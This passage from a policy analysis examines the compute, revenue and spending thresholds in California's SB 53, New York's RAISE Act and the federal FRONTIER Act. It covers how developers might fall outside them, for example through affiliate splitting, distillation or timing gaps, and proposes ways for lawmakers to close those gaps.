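This is a strong argument against lowering the thresholds until they cover every dangerous model. Once thousands of people can make such a model for less than $1 million, requiring a safety framework from each of them would protect nobody, because those who intend harm would not file one honestly. Disclosure is most useful while few companies can build such models and others still have time to prepare.

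### Ways to close the gaps

The simplest change would be for California to keep its compute threshold and put full duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. This would cover SSI as soon as it began a training run above the compute threshold, without affecting ordinary start-ups. If lawmakers worried that SSI might need less compute than that, they could drop the compute condition for companies above the spending threshold. Compute alone should not be enough for full duties, since cheaper chips will soon let ordinary start-ups cross the threshold.

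Efficient models need a different remedy. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a test of capability, which seems the natural choice, would give developers "quite perverse incentives" not to look for dangerous abilities. Those incentives would be especially harmful because the public relies on developers' own research to learn about the risks. Dangerous abilities may also first appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

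The July 2025 amendments to California's bill would have required a large developer to report the first time a model reached a danger level that it had set itself. A developer could have avoided reporting by setting the level high or testing rarely. By September, the bill no longer included this requirement.

A law can reduce the incentive by making the duty to test independent of the results. It could require every developer above a modest compute threshold to run the same basic tests, and impose further duties only on those whose models did badly. A government laboratory could test open-weight models without the developer's help, but only after the weights were public. In a note, Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a cautiously drafted trigger might be reasonable for models that *clearly* show certain highly dangerous abilities.

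Regulators could also designate individual developers or models, as the European Commission can. According to the working group, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Commission may consider a model's size, training data, energy use, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to risky models below the compute threshold. With this power, an American agency could have examined R1 soon after its release, instead of waiting for a new law.

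Designation gives officials more discretion, which worried the trade associations. Some of the limits that Anthropic proposes for an agency's power to block models could also limit this discretion, such as treating equally capable models alike and letting developers appeal quickly to a court. Designation would also work better for published models than for SSI, because an agency can't designate a model it doesn't know about. The agency could identify such developers if every company had to send it a short confidential notice when beginning a training run above 10^26 operations or planning to spend more than $1 billion on AI research in a year. The notice would cost a company with billions of dollars almost nothing.

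## Whether developers can avoid the thresholds

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act starts in January 2027. Nobody seems to have documented a company reorganising or scaling down a training run to escape either law, so most claims about evasion are predictions. But developers already use techniques that would make evasion possible, and some developers will fall outside a threshold without intending to.

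| Route | Revenue test | Research spending test | Training compute test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the work among companies | Works if the law ignores affiliates | Works if the law ignores affiliates | May work if each company does part of the training |
| Having a partner pay for computing | No effect | May work | No effect |
| Classing revenue as non-AI | Works only against AI-derived revenue | No effect | No effect |
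| Counting compute narrowly | No effect | No effect | Works if the rules are loose |
| Building on another model | No effect | Lowers spending | Lowers compute |
| Growing faster than the look-back period | Works for up to a year | Works for less time | No effect |

Gross revenue is the hardest of these measures to disguise, because auditors and tax authorities already check it. Training compute is the easiest to reduce without breaking any rule.

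### Splitting a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a developer could avoid the $1 billion threshold they propose by dividing its research among several companies. A developer that spends $1.6 billion a year on research, for example, could divide the work among four companies that each spend $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute has no rule for counting affiliated companies' spending together, so a regulator would have to rely on general law.

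Ball and Ramakrishnan list four legal tools that deal with tricks similar to splitting a company to stay under the thresholds. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a sham company and hold its owners responsible. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat separate companies as one employer if they operate as a single business, and banking law groups companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tools to work even better for AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to split one would be obvious.

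People would probably notice if a developer split itself into smaller companies to stay under a threshold. But courts mainly use veil piercing and bankruptcy pooling to decide who pays a debt, so a regulator might need years in court to apply them to a reporting threshold. An affiliate rule counts the companies together from the start. SB 53, in the text archived by AGORA, includes anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, "directly or indirectly". New York uses the same wording.

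The FRONTIER Act's definition is narrower because the U.S. House text counts only control "through an intermediary". If a technology company directly owns an AI laboratory, SB 53 adds the parent's revenue to the laboratory's. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act does so only if there is an intermediary, such as a holding company, between them. A court might read the definition more broadly, but Congress could settle the matter by adding "directly or".

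None of the three texts defines control. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes SB 53's affiliates as "potentially including major investors". On that reading, a start-up with no sales could enter the large tier because of an investor's revenue. A stake like Nvidia's in SSI, roughly 15 percent, probably does not amount to control by itself, though board seats or a veto over major decisions could change that. A start-up could sell investors non-voting shares to stay out of the large tier.

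SB 53 has another gap, because its affiliate rule adds up revenue but not compute. Suppose one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues the training with another 8 × 10^25. The finished model took more than 10^26 operations in total, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. Read literally, this definition covers neither company. The New York State Senate text avoids the problem by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which SB 53 does not do.

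Selling a finished model raises a similar problem, because a buyer that has not trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer under SB 53. New York would at least learn about some sales, because a large developer must renew its ownership statement when it transfers a frontier model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps the developer continue the suspended work. Such an order deals well with reorganized companies, but it can be issued only after the Secretary of Commerce has found an imminent catastrophic risk.

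### Partners and reclassified revenue

AI laboratories often receive computing from their investors. Suppose a laboratory spends $250 million of its own money on AI each year and receives another $150 million worth of computing from a cloud company in exchange for shares. Over three years, the total is $1.2 billion if the computing counts, which is above the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, and $750 million if it does not. The act counts amounts "paid or incurred", which leaves room to argue over whether computing received in exchange for shares counts.

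SB 1047 dealt well with discounted or donated computing by valuing it at average market prices for cloud services, whatever the developer had paid. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, goes further and treats companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. A compute test needs no pricing rule for donated computing, since a training run takes the same number of operations whoever pays for it.

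A developer can also stay below a revenue threshold by selling through a partner that keeps much of the revenue. If an independent distributor sells $900 million worth of access to a laboratory's model and pays the laboratory $300 million, the laboratory stays below SB 53's $500 million threshold. The affiliate rule does not count the distributor's revenue, because the distributor is independent. Few companies would give up that much income just to avoid publishing a safety framework, but a laboratory might make such a deal for ordinary commercial reasons.

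Classing revenue as non-AI is a problem only for tests based on AI-derived revenue, such as the one Anthropic proposed in June 2026. Suppose a company sells $2 billion worth of office software with an AI assistant built in. If it attributes 20 percent of the price to the assistant, its AI-derived revenue is $400 million, which is below the threshold, but at 30 percent it is $600 million, which is above. Both percentages could be defensible. Anthropic's alternative test of research spending would still cover many such companies.

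### Counting less compute

The best-documented example of narrow accounting comes from DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the cost of a more powerful model in the R1 series, whose outputs DeepSeek had used to improve V3. The report shows how little a very capable model can appear to cost, although DeepSeek was not trying to avoid a legal threshold.

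In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, also proposed narrow counting rules that would leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of a project. Casper and colleagues would instead count nearly everything and require an itemised report that auditors could check, with reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.

A developer could exclude two kinds of costs, and both exclusions need safeguards. It could leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing a model for national security dangers, so that the law does not discourage that work. Because a company might label ordinary training as safety work, it would have to justify each exclusion in its report. A developer could also leave out the cost of open models and data that it obtained free from others. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then treating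 it as free, regulators could count anything the same company had released in roughly the previous six months.

Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the law. Machine-written training data takes a lot of computing but little money, while human-written data costs a lot but takes no computing, so a developer can lower one total by raising the other. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both thresholds, which meant a developer could avoid the law by reducing whichever was easier. A developer could avoid SB 53's full duties in the same way, because they apply only above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

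*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, examines four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. The paper discusses the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order used the same 10^26 threshold as the later state laws.

| Technique | Effect on training compute | What Pistillo and Villalobos recommend |
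|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Moves training to a later phase, which a law may not count | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Reusing a trained model as a teacher | Cuts it by up to about ten times | Cover the new model if its teacher is above the threshold; otherwise use a threshold ten times lower |
| Model expansion, which adds untrained parts to a trained model | Cuts it by 20 to 76 percent | Lower a 10^26 threshold to 5 × 10^25, or even 2 × 10^25 |
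| More computing for each answer | Cuts it by about 100 times, if each answer uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing | Convert the extra computing into training compute and add it to the total |

The 15 percent figure comes from a scaling law. If a model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, then cutting the loss by 2 percent takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much compute. Pistillo and Villalobos chose 2 percent because a smaller improvement would be hard to tell from random variation, and they rounded the extra 14.4 percent up to 15. This rule would exempt the many people who lightly adapt open models, including those who made the more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on one website. But it measures noticeable improvement in general ability, and much less fine-tuning can teach a model a narrow, dangerous skill.

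SB 53 closes the fine-tuning loophole more simply by counting all later training a developer applies to a model. It does not address the savings from reuse, expansion or longer reasoning.

Those savings are real, but their size is uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure the savings. In one comparison, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold saving and well short of tenfold. Using more compute for each answer makes every answer more expensive, so avoiding a law this way would be costly for a product with millions of users. Developers have good commercial reasons to use all four techniques anyway, and a regulator could rarely prove that a developer had used them to stay below a threshold.

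Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a smaller model distilled from it. SB 53 would still apply to this developer, because training the teacher is enough to make it a frontier developer. A large developer would also have to cover the teacher in its safety framework. But it would not have to publish a report on the distilled model, which is the one the public uses.

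New York's original act might have required a public report for a distilled model. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the act defined distillation as supervised learning that gives a smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that this definition did not cover a model trained by reinforcement learning, or one that outperformed the larger model it learned from. The FRONTIER Act uses broader language for its emergency orders, which also apply to later models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs. Lawmakers could use similar language to decide which models need a public report.

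### The timing gap

A developer that grows quickly can avoid SB 53's full duties for a while, because the law applies its revenue threshold to the preceding calendar year. If a developer has already trained a frontier model and earns $90 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, it stays outside the large tier until January 2028, whatever it releases in 2027.

Suppose also that it spends $600 million on AI in 2026, its first year, and $1.8 billion in 2027, spread evenly over each year, and that it sets the 2027 budget in advance. If all three tests were fully in force, they would cover it at different times:

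| Test | When the main duties apply |
|---|---|
| Carnegie sample statute | January 1, 2027, because it plans to spend more than $1 billion that year |
| FRONTIER Act | It enters the large tier on April 1, 2027, and its safety framework is due by June 30 |
| SB 53 | January 1, 2028 |

The FRONTIER Act's monthly test is faster because the developer already has more than $50 million in revenue, and its total AI spending passes $1 billion during March.

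The delay under SB 53 can have a lasting effect on what a company must publish about a model. If a company that will become a large developer in January 2028 releases a powerful model in November 2027, it has to publish only the basic report. From January its safety framework must cover that model, but it has to publish a summary of the model's risk assessments only if it substantially modifies the model and releases it again. A company that expected to become large could release its next model in December instead of January to avoid publishing the summary. Nobody has documented such a case, and competition gives companies much stronger reasons to release early.

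A long look-back period also keeps companies covered after they shrink. If this developer stopped all its AI work at the end of 2027, it would remain in the FRONTIER Act's large tier until July 2030. Under SB 53, it would leave the large tier in January 2029 if its 2028 revenue was no more than $500 million.

### Moving to another state

Moving its headquarters does little to help a company avoid New York's law, which applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. To avoid the law, a developer in Texas would have to keep New Yorkers from using its model.

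SB 53 contains no such limit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California law as explicitly written to apply beyond state borders. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) thought it unclear whether any developer would be subject to only one of the two laws. This could happen to a laboratory that trains a model outside New York and uses it only internally, also outside New York. New York's law would not apply to that model. SB 53 might apply, based on its wording alone, although a court could require some connection to California.

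California and New York now have matching thresholds, which removes one reason for developers to favour California. A start-up with no revenue and a $300 million training run could have avoided the full duties of New York's original act by keeping its model out of the state. Under the amended act, it has only light duties in either state. The remaining differences, such as New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, hardly justify giving up customers there.

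The states' compute thresholds match now but may not stay that way, because California must reconsider its definitions every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that states with the same threshold may count compute differently. For example, when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, one state might count the repeated work and another might not. A model just above 10^26 operations in one state could then be just below it in the other.

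### What federal preemption would change

The FRONTIER Act would make the choice of state matter much less. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers existing laws, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from its harms.

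This protection covers any company that builds or owns an AI model, including those too small for the act to regulate. A developer of an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no federal duties, and no state could require it to disclose its catastrophic risks. The act would also make loopholes in the federal definitions more valuable. A laboratory kept out of the large tier by the affiliate wording can still have full duties in California today, but under the act it would probably have only the lightest federal ones.

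### Foreign developers

New York's law applies to foreign models that New Yorkers can use, but it is harder to enforce abroad. The law firm BurgherGray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) argues that the state's attorney general has no practical way to obtain records or collect penalties from a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States. BurgherGray was writing about the original act, but the amendment does not solve this problem. The firm worries that the law will burden American companies but not their foreign competitors.

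A foreign developer with American offices and paying customers has good reason to comply because it has business to lose, while one that only publishes its weights online has very little reason. The competitive harm to American companies is probably small as long as the rules require only disclosure.

The FRONTIER Act covers companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", so it applies more clearly to foreign developers, but this doesn't make fines easier to collect. Its emergency orders might be more useful, because they also bind anyone who knowingly works with the developer to keep a suspended model available. That could include an American cloud company that hosts the model, but not people who have already downloaded it.
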